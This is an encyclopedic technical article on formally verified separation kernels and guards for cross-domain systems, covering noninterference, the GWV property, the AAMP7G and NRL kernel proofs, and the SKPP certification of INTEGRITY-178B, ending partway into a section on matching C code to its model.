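# Formally verified separation kernels and guards in cross-domain systems

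## What a cross-domain system is and what a proof about one says

A cross-domain system is equipment that gives access to, or moves data between, networks of different classification under a fixed policy. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and some operators of critical infrastructure use them because they keep their sensitive data on separate networks and still need some of it elsewhere. Most of the security depends on two components. A kernel, the innermost layer of an operating system, keeps the networks apart inside the machine, and a guard inspects each message and decides whether it may cross. Since about 1980 computer scientists have tried to prove mathematically that particular kernels and guards do this correctly. Designs published in 2026 raise the same problem for AI model weights. They put hardware limits on what may leave a weight enclave, an isolated part of a data centre that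 holds the systems with direct access to the weights.

### Why networks stay apart and data still crosses

A government department may run one internet-connected network for everyday work and another for SECRET material. Each is a security domain, meaning a system or group of systems under one security policy and one owner. The more trusted of any two domains is called the high side, and the other the low side. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the main threats in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019). An attacker on the low side may send malicious content to damage the high side, or software that sends secrets back. Someone on the high side may also release secrets to the low side, deliberately or by mistake.

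The simplest defence is an air gap, meaning no connection at all, but it rarely lasts. The high side needs software patches, its analysts want bulk data from less sensitive networks, and military systems have to exchange messages with civilian ones, so staff end up carrying files across on removable media. ASD counts this as a temporary connection, usually one without content filtering or a detailed audit trail, and notes public cases in which attackers crossed an air gap this way. A cross-domain system replaces removable media with a connection that blocks everything the policy doesn't explicitly allow.

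An access system lets one person view and type into several domains from one desk. Without one, the user needs a separate computer for each network and either turns from one to the next or uses a switch to share one keyboard and screen among them. *vCDS* (Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues) calls the first arrangement a "swivel-chair setup". In an access system, keystrokes go to each domain and screen images come back, but files don't move between domains. The user must be cleared for the most sensitive domain on the screen, and can still type a secret into the wrong window.

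A transfer system moves the data itself, in one direction or both. In such a system, a guard checks each message's format, classification label and contents against the rules for release. A data diode is a link built so that data can physically travel in only one direction. A diode that points upward, toward the high side, prevents any leak through that link but can let malware in. One that points downward lets out whatever the high side sends, so it needs a guard in front of it. The common TCP protocol requires the receiver to acknowledge each delivery, which is impossible across a diode. Equipment on the sending side therefore ends the TCP connection and passes the data on using a protocol that needs no reply. For two-way transfer, designers commonly install a pair of diodes, each with its own filters.

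Even a good guard can miss hidden data, because there are practically unlimited ways to hide it inside valid data. ASD concludes that a system handling complex file types can reduce the rate of a leak but is unlikely to eliminate it. Hidden data travels over a covert channel, which is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as the spacing of words in a document or the timing of messages.

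### One machine that behaves like several

The trusted computing base of a system is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Designers in the 1970s hoped to shrink it to a single kernel that would enforce one rule on every program, that information may flow up in classification but never down. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained why this approach worked poorly for guards.

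His example was the ACCAT Guard, which connected a highly classified system to a less classified one. It let messages pass freely up to the more classified system, but a human officer had to decide whether to release messages going down. Its designers built it on KSOS, a kernel that allowed only upward flow, so every downward message needed a "trusted process" that was allowed to violate the kernel's rule. Verifying these processes took far more effort than planned. Worse, there was no definition of security for a kernel combined with such processes, so nobody could state the theorem to be proved.

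Rushby's remedy starts by imagining that each component has its own computer in its own box, with wires only between components that need to communicate. For a guard, one wire runs from the High box to the Guard box and another from the Guard box to the Low box, but none runs directly from High to Low. Security then depends only on the wiring, which anyone can inspect, and on the program in the Guard box, however bad the software in the other boxes is.

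Separate boxes are expensive and take up space, so the second step is a kernel that makes a single processor behave like the boxes and wires, closely enough that no component can detect the difference. Rushby named this a separation kernel. It divides the computer into partitions (he called them "regimes") that can communicate only over configured channels. Because the kernel contains no rules about classification, one team can verify it without knowing what any message means, while another verifies the guard as if it ran alone on its own computer.

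The Secure User Environment (SUE), from Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, was a working separation kernel that ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including data. Its designers kept it small by leaving out features. Each partition had a fixed block of memory and ran until it yielded the processor. The designers also banned direct memory access, which lets a disk or network device write to memory without passing through the processor's memory protection.

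To verify such a kernel Rushby proposed a method called proof of separability. Take two partitions, Red and Black, and for each define a function that picks out of the whole machine's state the part which that partition can see. Suppose the kernel carries out an instruction for Red and the machine goes from state X to state Y. Two equations must hold:

- RED(Y) = REDOP(RED(X)): Red's part changes exactly as it would on a private machine executing the corresponding operation REDOP.
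- BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X): Black's part does not change.

Four further conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next instruction. Earlier methods could not even express questions about interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, even though a separation kernel does little besides handle interrupts.

### MILS: assembling a system from verified parts

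Rushby's idea grew into an architecture known as MILS, for Multiple Independent Levels of Security. (ASD uses the same initials for the practice of running one network per classification.) *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008) divides the design work into two levels. At the policy level, engineers draw boxes and arrows and make each trusted box as small and simple as they can. They ignore cost at this level, so they can split one complicated trusted box into several simple ones. At the resource-sharing level, they decide which boxes will share a processor, a disk or a network cable, and use separation kernels and similar components to keep those boxes apart.

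An argument that the finished system is secure then needs evidence of four things: (1) each trusted component obeys its own local policy; (2) the local policies, given the arrows in the diagram, together amount to the policy of the whole system; (3) each shared resource keeps its users apart; and (4) the shared resources, as configured, together reproduce the diagram. The commercial hope was that suppliers would sell components with the first and third pieces of evidence, leaving the buyer's engineers to supply the other two. In 2008, however, all the MILS requirement sets being prepared were for resource-sharing components, so independent evidence about the kernel was going to arrive well before independent evidence about the guard. Boettcher and colleagues could only say they believed that similar documents for guards would help to create a market.

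Separation kernels have stayed small. In *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017), Zhao, Sanán and colleagues compared twenty implementations, and every one whose size they could establish had fewer than ten thousand lines of code. The trusted computing base of a MILS transfer system is larger because it also includes the processor, the guard, the library code under the guard and the configuration that defines which channels exist.

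### Noninterference, and why a guard needs a special version

Proof of separability covers partitions with no channels between them, but a guard needs channels to work. Rushby's first solution, in 1981, was to remove the permitted channels for the proof. Where a sender writes and a receiver reads one shared piece of memory, the proof replaces it with two unconnected copies. If the partitions can then be proved completely isolated, he argued, that memory must have been the only channel. Rushby (1992) reported in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that the conditions for complete isolation had survived scrutiny with minor corrections, but that this argument was subtly flawed. Permitted communication therefore needed its own definition.

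Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had supplied the starting point in 1982. Noninterference is the property that what one domain does makes no difference to what another, forbidden to hear from it, can observe. The formal version compares two runs of the same machine. Let α be any sequence of actions by all the domains, and let a be an action by the observing domain v, such as reading a file. Let purge(α, v) be the same sequence with every action deleted that comes from a domain forbidden to affect v. The machine is secure if, for every α and a,

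output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, v)), a)

where s₀ is the starting state and run gives the state that a sequence of actions leads to. In words, v gets the same answer whether or not the forbidden domains did anything.

An example system has three domains, High, Guard and Low. High may affect Guard and Guard may affect Low, but High may not affect Low directly. Guard and Low each have an in-tray that starts at 0. High's only action, *write*, puts a 1 in Guard's in-tray. Guard's only action, *release*, copies the value in its in-tray to Low's. Low then reads its in-tray.

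| Actions, in order | Left after plain purge | Left after intransitive purge | Low reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| write, release | release | write, release | 1 |
| release, write | release | release | 0 |
| write | nothing | nothing | 0 |

The first row violates plain noninterference. With High's action deleted, Low would read 0 instead of 1, so a guard fails the definition by passing on a message, which is its purpose. Declaring that High may affect Low would make the row pass, but it would also permit every leak from High to Low. In the 1980s, J. Thomas Haigh and William Young solved this by changing what the purge deletes. An action by High stays in the sequence if a later action by Guard could have carried its effect to Low. This is called intransitive noninterference because permission from High to Guard and from Guard to Low no longer implies permission from High to Low. All three rows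 satisfy this definition. If a faulty kernel let *write* land in Low's tray as well, Low would read 1 on the third row, the purged sequence would still give 0, and the proof attempt would correctly fail.

The property constrains only the route data takes, not its content, so a Guard that releases every file it receives satisfies the definition. Rushby made this point in a footnote about a similar design, an encryption device, calling what the intermediate components must do "a separate problem".

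The definition has weaknesses even as a statement about routes. In *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, van der Meyden (2007) reports his earlier finding that the Haigh–Young version allows some flows that the informal policy would forbid, and compares several stricter definitions. One lets an intermediary pass on only what the policy entitled it to learn, and a stricter one lets it pass on only what it had actually observed. He shows that the two are distinct and that both are strictly stronger than the Haigh–Young definition, so it is worth asking which definition a vendor used when it claims a proof of noninterference for a kernel.

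### From a specification to the code

A specification is a precise description of what a system may do. Refinement is a proof that every behaviour of the implementation is one the specification allows. For example, the specification of a guard for single numbers might allow it to block any number but release only those from 0 to 9. A programmer stores the number x in one byte and writes "if x ≤ 9, release x; otherwise block".

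The proof goes by cases. If the code blocks, the specification allows it. If the code releases, then x ≤ 9, and the proof must still show that x ≥ 0. That step fails, because on many machines a byte can hold any value from −128 to 127, and the code would release −1. Once the programmer adds the test x ≥ 0, the proof goes through. In a machine-checked proof, a program such as Isabelle/HOL or ACL2 checks every step and rejects any that does not follow. A tester could have found this error by trying all 256 values of the byte, but a thousand-bit message has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, which is too many to test.

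Refinement does not always preserve noninterference. The specification above permits the guard to block anything for any reason. Code that blocked a valid number whenever some secret bit was 1 would still refine the specification, but anyone on the low side who noticed the missing numbers would learn the bit. To ensure that noninterference holds for the code, engineers must either remove that freedom from the specification or prove noninterference for the code separately.

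For a long time, few projects extended their proofs to the code. Rushby noted that the KSOS team put its main effort into the specification and offered only "illustrative" proofs about the implementation. The seL4 microkernel later became the best-known example of a system whose proof covers its code.

A correct proof may not show that a real device is secure, because the proof may cover the wrong property, an assumption may be false, or the device may differ from the model.

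The theorem about the repaired number guard is true, but it covers the wrong property. It concerns the range of a number, whereas the owner wanted to protect secrets. Malicious software on the high side could encode a 256-bit encryption key in 78 single digits and send them one at a time, each conforming to the specification.

False assumptions tend to concern hardware. A proof about a kernel typically assumes that the processor's memory protection confines each partition. A network card with direct memory access bypasses that protection, so the theorem does not apply to a machine where the card is unconfined. The designers of the SUE banned direct memory access. Boettcher and colleagues still listed it as a problem 27 years later and looked to forthcoming processors for a solution.

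The gap between model and device is harder to spot because it consists of details the model leaves out. A model of a processor may include registers and memory but no cache, the small fast store that holds recently used data. On the real processor, untrusted software in a high partition can empty the cache to signal a 1 or leave it alone to signal a 0, and software in a low partition can read the bits by timing its own memory accesses. Boettcher and colleagues describe this channel as having fairly high bandwidth, and add that processor temperature can carry signals too. The moment at which a partition gives up the processor can also carry a signal. The SUE, whose partitions ran until they gave up the processor, looks vulnerable to this last channel if the receiving partition had a clock, and time does not appear in any of Rushby's six conditions.

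### Common Criteria levels

Governments mostly judge such evidence through the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating IT security. Its seven assurance levels run from EAL1, "functionally tested", through EAL4, "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". Since version 3.1, the standard has required a formal model of the security policy from EAL6 upwards, with a proof that the modelled system cannot reach an insecure state. EAL7 adds formal specifications of the system's functions and top-level design, with a proof that the two correspond. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that the highest levels require a formal proof that the security model and the functional specification correspond, a proof that does not extend to the code. A level grades the evidence, and the developer chooses which security functions the evidence covers.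 TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) therefore warns that a higher level does not by itself mean a more secure product. The US profile for separation kernels, the SKPP, aimed at roughly EAL7. ASD thinks it unlikely that any complete cross-domain system will go through its own High Assurance evaluation programme, because confidence gets harder to establish as complexity grows, and it encourages owners to build with separately evaluated components such as diodes.

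## Two early proofs, of the AAMP7G processor and a Naval Research Laboratory kernel

In the early 2000s, two American projects tied a machine-checked proof of separation to the code of a real product, which the KSOS team had mostly not done. Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, did this for a processor, and the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) did it for the kernel of an embedded device. In both projects, a theorem prover checked part of the argument, and people had to check the rest by reading it.

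### Partitions built into a processor

The AAMP7G, called the AAMP7 in early papers, belongs to a family of Rockwell Collins processors for embedded systems with safety or security requirements. Unusually, the processor itself is the separation kernel. Much of what it does depends on microcode, small programs inside the chip that carry out the instructions of ordinary software. An earlier processor, the JEM1, used a separate chip to manage its partitions. According to Rockwell Collins' *A High Assurance Partitioned Development Environment* (2003), the AAMP7's designers moved that unit onto the processor.

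Each partition runs until some event ends its turn. The processor then saves its registers in memory reserved for that partition, wipes itself, loads the next partition's saved registers and starts it. The microcode that manages partitions needs access to the tables that track them, so it runs with memory protection off. Greve, Richards and Wilding (2004) call this trusted microcode in *A Summary of Intrinsic Partitioning Verification*. They modelled this part of the microcode, which includes everything relevant to partitioning.

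### The GWV property

The engineers needed a definition of correct partitioning before they could prove anything, and no standard supplied one. In *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy*, Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet (2003) proposed the definition now known by their initials, GWV. Vanfleet worked for the US Department of Defense, so the customer's side helped write the definition.

GWV divides the state of the machine into named memory segments and uses five functions:

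- current(st) is the partition whose turn it is in machine state st.
- segs(p) is the set of segments belonging to partition p, which in practice means the segments its code can read.
- select(s, st) is the value of segment s in state st.
- dia(s), short for "direct interaction allowed", is the set of segments that may influence s.
- next(st) is the state after one step.

In words, the next value of a segment depends only on its present value, on which partition is running, and on those segments of the running partition that may influence it. In symbols, take any segment s and any two states st1 and st2, and let D = dia(s) ∩ segs(current(st1)). Suppose that:

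- current(st1) = current(st2);
- select(s, st1) = select(s, st2); and
- select(d, st1) = select(d, st2) for every d in D.

Then select(s, next(st1)) = select(s, next(st2)).

The two states may differ in everything else, including secrets in other partitions. Noninterference also compares two runs, but over action sequences of any length, whereas GWV compares single steps.

For example, suppose a machine has two partitions, Sender and Receiver. Sender has a private segment S, and Receiver has a private segment R. Sender can write to a shared buffer B, but only Receiver can read it. The settings are segs(Sender) = {S}, segs(Receiver) = {R, B}, dia(S) = {S}, dia(R) = {R, B} and dia(B) = {S, R, B}.

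| Running partition | Segment | D | Its next value may depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | S | {S} | S |
| Sender | B | {S} | B and S |
| Sender | R | empty | R |
| Receiver | S | empty | S |
| Receiver | B | {R, B} | B and R |
| Receiver | R | {R, B} | R and B |

Two states in which Sender is running can both have 0 in B and 5 in R, while S holds 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. When Sender copies S into B, B ends up different in the two states. GWV permits this because S is in D for B, and S already differed between the states. For R, however, D is empty, so R must come out the same in both states. If a faulty kernel let Sender write S straight into R, R would hold 0 in one state and 1 in the other, and the proof attempt would fail. When Receiver runs, it may copy B into R, so the value arrives by the permitted route. Nothing can travel back, because Receiver cannot influence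 S and Sender cannot read B.

R can change from 5 to 6 during Sender's turn, provided it does so in both states. Rushby's equation BLACK(Y) = BLACK(X) would forbid that, because it requires the idle partition's memory to stay unchanged. Greve and colleagues wanted to allow counters that run by themselves and data that arrives from outside while another partition has the processor. They contrast their rule with that of MASK, a separation kernel that the Defense Department began to develop in 1997. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015) describes MASK as letting a step by one partition change another only if the two had permission to communicate. MASK's permissions covered whole partitions, whereas GWV can treat an inbox differently from the program memory beside it.

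The 2003 paper supports its definition, GWV, with ACL2 proofs that three properties others had suggested for separation kernels are special cases of it. Exfiltration is the rule that a running partition cannot affect segments it has no permission to influence. Infiltration is the rule that a running partition's memory does not depend on any other partition's. Mediation is the rule that any effect on a segment depends only on that segment and the running partition's memory.

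The paper also uses GWV to prove a property of a simple guard, which it calls a firewall. Partition f cleans data and places it in a segment called *outbox*, which belongs to partition b. Sensitive data proved hard to define, so the paper uses an abstract label, "black", for any segment that contains none. It assumes that a machine whose segments are all black cannot produce a non-black segment, that f never turns a black outbox non-black, and that only memory belonging to f can influence b from outside. ACL2 proved from GWV and these assumptions that if b's memory starts out black, it stays black after any number of steps. *Remarks on the GWV Firewall* (van der Meyden, 2010) later gave a more general version with a simpler structure.

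All of the filtering is in the assumption about f, so the theorem, like noninterference, concerns only the route data takes. Greve and colleagues argued in 2004 that because the firewall proof needed nothing else from the kernel, GWV must capture an important part of what a kernel does. That is reasonable, but the firewall was not an independent test, because the firewall proof led the team to its formulation of GWV, according to slides from Rockwell Collins' *High Confidence Software and Systems* (2004).

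### From the property to the microcode

To apply GWV to the AAMP7, the team hand-wrote a model of the trusted microcode in about 3,000 lines of ACL2, a form of Lisp. The model follows the microcode address by address. For example, it reads a partition's number from a record in memory at one address and stores that number as the current partition at the next. The team wanted the model to be concrete enough to leave no design decisions between it and the implementation, which was one interpretation of what the Common Criteria required of a low-level design.

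They also modeled memory as the microcode programmer sees it, as a single sequence of addresses with two operations, read and write. This made the proof much harder. In a model that stores each table separately, a write to one table cannot change the others. With a single sequence of addresses, the prover must prove each time that two addresses differ, even when the microcode has computed them from pointers stored elsewhere. The team had to develop a systematic method and libraries of lemmas for this reasoning.

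The finished proof has three parts. The first contains the theorems about GWV itself, including the firewall. The second proves that an abstract model of the processor satisfies GWV, and the third proves that the detailed model corresponds to the abstract one. Unlike in the 2003 version, dia and segs in the final theorem come from the processor's own tables, so the team also had to prove that no step of the model changes them. The theorem applies only if the machine starts in a secure state, with well-formed tables that don't overlap.

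Someone therefore has to show separately that the machine starts with the right tables. Greve and colleagues had already said in a footnote that the policy did not cover start-up. If an engineer mistakenly gave High direct access to Low, the processor would enforce that configuration and the theorem would still be true.

The model could also be wrong. AMD had avoided much of this risk in its work on floating-point circuits by using a program to translate the chip design into ACL2. Rockwell Collins used a handwritten model and relied on people to compare it with the microcode. An NSA evaluation team did this review in March 2004. Rockwell Collins supplied listings of the microcode and the model, cross-references between their lines, and an explanation of both languages. It also supplied the source code of a tool that finds the trusted-mode sequences, since the proof would not have covered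 any sequence missing from the model.

The company's engineers had spent nearly all their time on the proofs, but the evaluators could replay them on a computer in about four hours. The evaluators spent most of their time comparing the model with the microcode, and the engineers had kept the memory model simple to help them. Greve and colleagues called this a good trade because it moved difficulty from the step people check to the step a machine checks. The argument is sound, because the machine catches mistakes in a hard proof, whereas a tired reviewer can miss a mismatch between two listings.

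The certification was still under way when Greve, Richards and Wilding wrote. The NSA approved the processor in 2005 for systems that handle data at several classification levels at once. Zhao lists the AAMP7G as one of only two separation kernels certified at EAL7, but Greve, Richards and Wilding claimed only that they aimed to meet the formal-methods requirements of standards such as the Common Criteria. An NSA approval is not in itself a Common Criteria certificate. The theorem covers which memory can influence which, but not timing channels. The review compared the model with microcode listings, so assurance about the circuits beneath the microcode has to come from other evidence.

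### Criticism and revision of GWV

Alves-Foss and Taylor (2004), two researchers at the University of Idaho, tried to relate GWV to other security definitions and found that readers could easily misapply it. They asked the policy's creators for details and published the answers, along with their own corrections, in *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy*.

One ambiguity was how much computation the function *next* covers. The 2003 paper describes it as a single step, but that step can be a partition's whole turn, from loading its registers to saving them and wiping the processor, rather than one instruction. GWV compares memory only at the "cut points" between turns. A kernel could therefore satisfy GWV while letting Sender write a secret into a forbidden segment, provided Sender restored the old value before the turn ended. This might do no harm in ordinary memory, but if the segment controls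 an output device, the device may already have sent the secret.

Another problem is that dia can express rules that ordinary hardware cannot enforce. Suppose Sender has a second private segment T, and the policy lets S, but not T, influence the buffer. Sender's program can load T into a register and then store it in the buffer, because an ordinary processor doesn't track where a register's value came from. Alves-Foss and Taylor therefore require the policy to let every segment a partition can read influence every segment it can write. As a result, the kernel won't stop a guard from copying top-secret data into a secret segment.

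Their most serious example adds an untrusted audit program to the firewall. The firewall reads seg1, cleans the data and writes it to *outbox*. The audit program also reads seg1, to log what passes. The policy permits seg1 to influence *outbox*, but GWV restricts only where data comes from, not which partition moves it. The audit program could therefore copy uncleaned data from seg1 into *outbox* without violating GWV.

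This does not refute the 2003 firewall theorem, which assumed that any memory able to influence *outbox* from outside b belongs to f alone. The audit program breaks that assumption by sharing seg1. But an engineer might well want a second program to read a guard's input for logging, and might not notice that the theorem no longer applied. Alves-Foss and Taylor proposed adding the partition's identity to dia, and wrote that they were not suggesting GWV had major flaws.

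They then proved that GWV is at least as strong as noninterference and supports the intransitive kind that guards need. To do so, they had to weaken one of the standard conditions, which required a partition's memory to stay unchanged when a forbidden partition runs. Their version lets the memory change, provided it changes in the same way whatever the forbidden partition holds.

Later versions of the property adopted the suggestion about identity. One version, described by Zhao, replaces dia(s) with diaStrong(s, p), the segments that may influence s while partition p is running. In the audit example, diaStrong(outbox, firewall) would be {seg1} and diaStrong(outbox, audit) would be empty, so the uncleaned copy would violate the property. A revision called GWVr1 similarly puts each movement of data under the control of a particular agent. The original GWV also fits only kernels that have a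 strict, fixed schedule and an internal state that partitions cannot influence. For more dynamic kernels, GWVr2 replaces dia with a graph of information flows. It was later used in analyzing the commercial kernel INTEGRITY-178B.

### The Naval Research Laboratory kernel

NRL's work on separation kernels began with cryptographic equipment. *Verifying a Separation Kernel for a Cryptographic Device* (Heitmeyer, 2002) describes PEIP, a family of devices that encrypt and decrypt data for the US Navy. The first model was already in use aboard submarines. The second, PEIP II, would process data at many security levels, and the NSA required an "EAL7-like" evaluation of its separation kernel.

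PEIP II gives each channel its own memory and process. The device stores algorithms and keys in a shared memory and copies one of each into a channel's memory when it sets up the channel. One channel can encrypt with one key while another decrypts with a different key. The policy forbids any flow of data between channels.

The team reported its finished work in two papers, Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues (2006), in *Formal specification and verification of data separation in a separation kernel*, and Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues (2008), in *Applying Formal Methods to a Certifiably Secure Software System*. The kernel in them is probably PEIP II's, since most of the team and the kind of evaluation match. Their method starts from a compact model, the top-level specification, which contains only what is needed to reason about security. Its state records which partition is processing data,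 what each memory area contains and whether the kernel has wiped it. Zhao sets out the five properties that together define data separation:

- No-Exfiltration: if an event in partition j changes a memory area, that area belongs to j.
- No-Infiltration: if two states agree on all of partition i's memory, they still agree on it after the same event.
- Separation of Control: if partition j is not processing data before or after an event, the event leaves j's memory unchanged.
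- Temporal Separation: when no partition is processing data, every partition's data areas are clear.
- Kernel Integrity: processing in a partition leaves the shared memory unchanged.

Temporal Separation ensures that when the device reuses a channel for a new purpose, nothing from the previous use remains. Together, the five properties are stricter than GWV and do not permit a guard. If the shared buffer from the earlier example belonged to Receiver, Sender's write would violate No-Exfiltration. If it belonged to Sender, Receiver's copying from it would violate No-Infiltration. If it lay in the shared memory, Sender's write would violate Kernel Integrity. These restrictions suit a cryptographic device, whose channels have no reason to communicate.

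The team proved the specification's properties in PVS, a theorem prover for which NRL had built an interface called TAME. TAME's steps resemble those of a proof on paper, such as "use induction" or "apply the lemma". To prove that Temporal Separation holds in every reachable state, for instance, one shows that the data areas are clear at the start and that no kind of event can break the property. A compact model makes this easier because it has few kinds of event to consider. NRL had earlier used TAME to check seven security properties of the first PEIP model's specification, such as the erasure of keys when someone tampers with the device. TAME verified six of them within minutes each, and the analysis showed that the specification violated the other.

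The kernel had about 3,000 lines of C and assembly, according to Zhao and colleagues. To connect the code to the specification, the team annotated it with preconditions and postconditions, which state what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. For example, a function that clears a buffer might have the precondition that the buffer lies within the current partition and the postcondition that every byte in it is zero. The team then sorted the code into three categories. Only the first, less than 10 percent of the code, needed formal verification, and Heitmeyer and colleagues describe the proofs for the other two as relatively trivial. If the percentage refers to lines, the first category had fewer than about 300.

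The evidence for the Common Criteria evaluation consisted of the specification, the formal statement of data separation, the PVS proof, the sorted code, and a demonstration that the code conforms to the specification. The only part the paper describes as mechanised is the proof about the specification.

### What machines checked and what people checked

| Step | AAMP7G | NRL kernel |
|---|---|---|
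| The abstract model satisfies the security property | ACL2 | PVS |
| A detailed model matches the abstract one | ACL2 | No separate detailed model |
| The code matches the lowest model | People, comparing listings line by line | People, arguing from annotated code |
| Finding the code that matters for security | A tool, whose source the reviewers received | People, sorting the code into categories |

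Rockwell Collins completed a long and difficult proof about a detailed model, which left reviewers only a small gap to check between the model and the microcode. NRL's model was smaller and easier to reason about, but people had to argue by hand that the C code matched its abstract description of events. That argument also depended on sorting the code by its role in separation. In C, a function with a faulty pointer can write to any memory the kernel can reach, so even code with no role in separation must be checked to confirm that it touches no protected memory.

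## INTEGRITY-178B and the US certification rules for separation kernels

The NSA sent its own team to review the AAMP7G and asked for an "EAL7-like" evaluation of the Navy's cryptographic device. Neither arrangement gave other vendors a standard to build to. In 2003 the agency began work on such a standard, the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP). A protection profile is a Common Criteria document that lists what every product of one type must do and what evidence its developer must supply. Green Hills Software, a Californian maker of operating systems for embedded devices, won two certificates under the SKPP for its INTEGRITY-178B kernel. The company's *Security-Critical Overview* states that no other operating system has received one. The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011.

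### Writing the profile

The NSA gave the work to four people: Michael McEvilley of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Cynthia Irvine, Timothy Levin and Thuy Nguyen of the Naval Postgraduate School. They started from an unpublished draft by members of The Open Group, an industry consortium, and took four years. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, a December 2010 workshop paper by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, explains the team's choices. The separation kernel profile was the first US government profile for a product to require "high robustness", the Defense Department's top grade of protection. Robustness combines the strength of a mechanism with confidence that it works correctly. A kernel that met every EAL7 requirement would still fall short of high robustness if the evaluation left out the hardware.

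The access rule went through several versions. Under the SKPP, the owner of a system writes the policy into a "configuration vector", data that the kernel reads when it starts. The vector can hold two tables. The coarser one lists which partitions may send data to which, and the finer one lists which program may read or write which resource, such as a buffer. In the 2004 draft, both tables had to allow a flow of data. In August 2006 the team changed the rule so that a vendor could use either table alone. A month later the NSA told the team to let the finer table override the coarser one. Levin and colleagues list several objections to that order, including that it seemed arbitrary. The final rule, from October 2006, was a compromise.

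Suppose the partition table forbids any flow from High to Low, but the finer table permits one program in High to write to one buffer in Low. Under the 2004 rule, the kernel must block the write. The final rule requires this only if the partition table is switched on, so a kernel using the finer table alone allows the write.

The change also weakened the profile's treatment of covert channels. Evaluators need the partition table to decide which flows between partitions are illicit, and Levin and colleagues admit that without it the covert-channel requirements "would be vacuous". The final text still lets vendors omit the table. Levin and colleagues suggest that vendors implement the 2004 rule as the default, since it permits nothing that the final rule forbids.

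The profile also helps the owner find the programs that need special trust. The owner chooses a subset of the permitted flows that contains no loops. Any program that can cause a flow outside this subset must be trustworthy enough for all the data it can reach. For example, if Low may send to High, High to Guard, and Guard to Low, the flows form a loop. If the owner keeps the first two flows in the subset, Guard's write to Low falls outside it, so the program in Guard must be trusted. If data flows only from High through Guard to Low, there is no loop, so the subset can include every flow and this rule does not require special trust in the guard. In either case, the profile leaves others to determine whether the guard filters correctly.

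### What the profile asked of a vendor

The final text, the Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), bears the date 29 June 2007. The directorate was the part of the NSA responsible for protecting government systems. Its main demands on a vendor were:

- a formal model of the security policy visible at the kernel's interface;
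- tools that turn a readable configuration into the form the kernel loads, with evidence that they work;
- an analysis of covert channels;
- penetration testing by the NSA, to show that the kernel resists an attacker with "a high attack potential"; and
- a plan for keeping the rating when the product changes.

The AAMP7G proof assumed that the machine started with well-formed tables, and the requirement for configuration tools filled part of that gap. The owner was still responsible for ensuring that the tables expressed the right policy. For the formal model, a vendor could use the access rule itself or another definition, and Levin and colleagues mention the GWV property as an example.

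A commercial laboratory, COACT, evaluated the profile for the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which is managed by the NSA and issues Common Criteria certificates in the United States. NIAP's *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* (2007) records that the evaluation ended on 17 July 2007 and found the requirements consistent and technically sound. The validators thought the profile "a very good set of requirements" for particular high-assurance applications, and noted that it was not meant for general-purpose operating systems.

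If a kernel has covert channels, the profile assumes that every program running on it is trustworthy enough, given the data it can reach, to outweigh the risk that it will use them. Rushby, however, had wanted separation kernels so that the software in other partitions would not have to be trusted. The owner of a cross-domain system who fears malicious code on the high side cannot make the profile's assumption, and has to close the covert channels or slow them until the remaining leak is tolerable.

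### The property proved for INTEGRITY-178B

INTEGRITY-178B is a real-time operating system, which schedules tasks to guarantee that they meet their deadlines. It was first sold for aircraft, where a fault in one program must not disturb another, so the kernel already separated programs in memory and time. It had also met Level A of DO-178B, the strictest level of the US aviation rules for software. In *An interview with Green Hills Software's CTO David Kleidermacher* (Schnakenburg, 2009), Kleidermacher said that the F-22 and F-35 fighters had driven the security evaluation because they would exchange sensitive data over networks. Green Hills Software (2005) announced in August of that year that the evaluation was under way, almost two years before the profile it would be judged against was final.

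Raymond Richards of Rockwell Collins, who had worked on the AAMP7G proof, described the mathematics in the book chapter *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel* (Richards 2010). The evaluation used three grades of rigour. Formal evidence has machine-checked proofs, informal evidence is a prose argument, and semiformal evidence here meant mathematics whose proofs were not all machine-checked.

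| Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| Model of the security policy | Formal |
| Specification of the kernel's functions | Formal |
| High-level design | Semiformal |
| Low-level design | Semiformal |
| Match between two of these documents | Formal if both are formal, otherwise semiformal |

In INTEGRITY-178B, a program's behaviour can influence what the kernel runs next, so the team used GWVr2, the version of GWV for kernels without a fixed schedule.

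Divide the state of the machine into elements. For each element, list the elements that may influence its next value, and call the complete set of lists the graph. Now imagine one copy of the kernel for every element. Each copy computes only its own element, and receives as input only what the graph lists for that element. Let system* be the machine that assembles the results. The theorem is that for every state of interest,

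system(state) = system*(graph, state)

If a copy computes the right value without access to some element, that element cannot have influenced the result. The theorem therefore guarantees that the graph includes every flow of information.

The Sender and Receiver partitions from the AAMP7G example show this. During Sender's turn, the kernel copies Sender's private segment S into the shared buffer B and leaves Receiver's private segment R unchanged. In the graph, S and B each depend on S, and R depends on R. The copy that computes B receives S and gets the right answer. If a fault made the kernel also write S into R, the copy that computes R still wouldn't receive S, so it couldn't always match the real kernel's result and the proof would fail.

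The engineers could make that proof succeed by adding S to the list for R. As Richards points out, a graph in which every element depends on every other always satisfies the theorem, so GWVr2 by itself doesn't rule out any flow. Proving it shows that the list of flows is complete, but somebody still has to check that the policy permits every flow on the list.

### Matching the C code to the model

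Most of the kernel is written in C. The Common Criteria do not allow source code to serve as its own low-level design, so the team modelled the code in ACL2 and people had to compare the two by hand, which is slow. To make the comparison easier, the team aimed to give every action in the code exactly one counterpart in the model.

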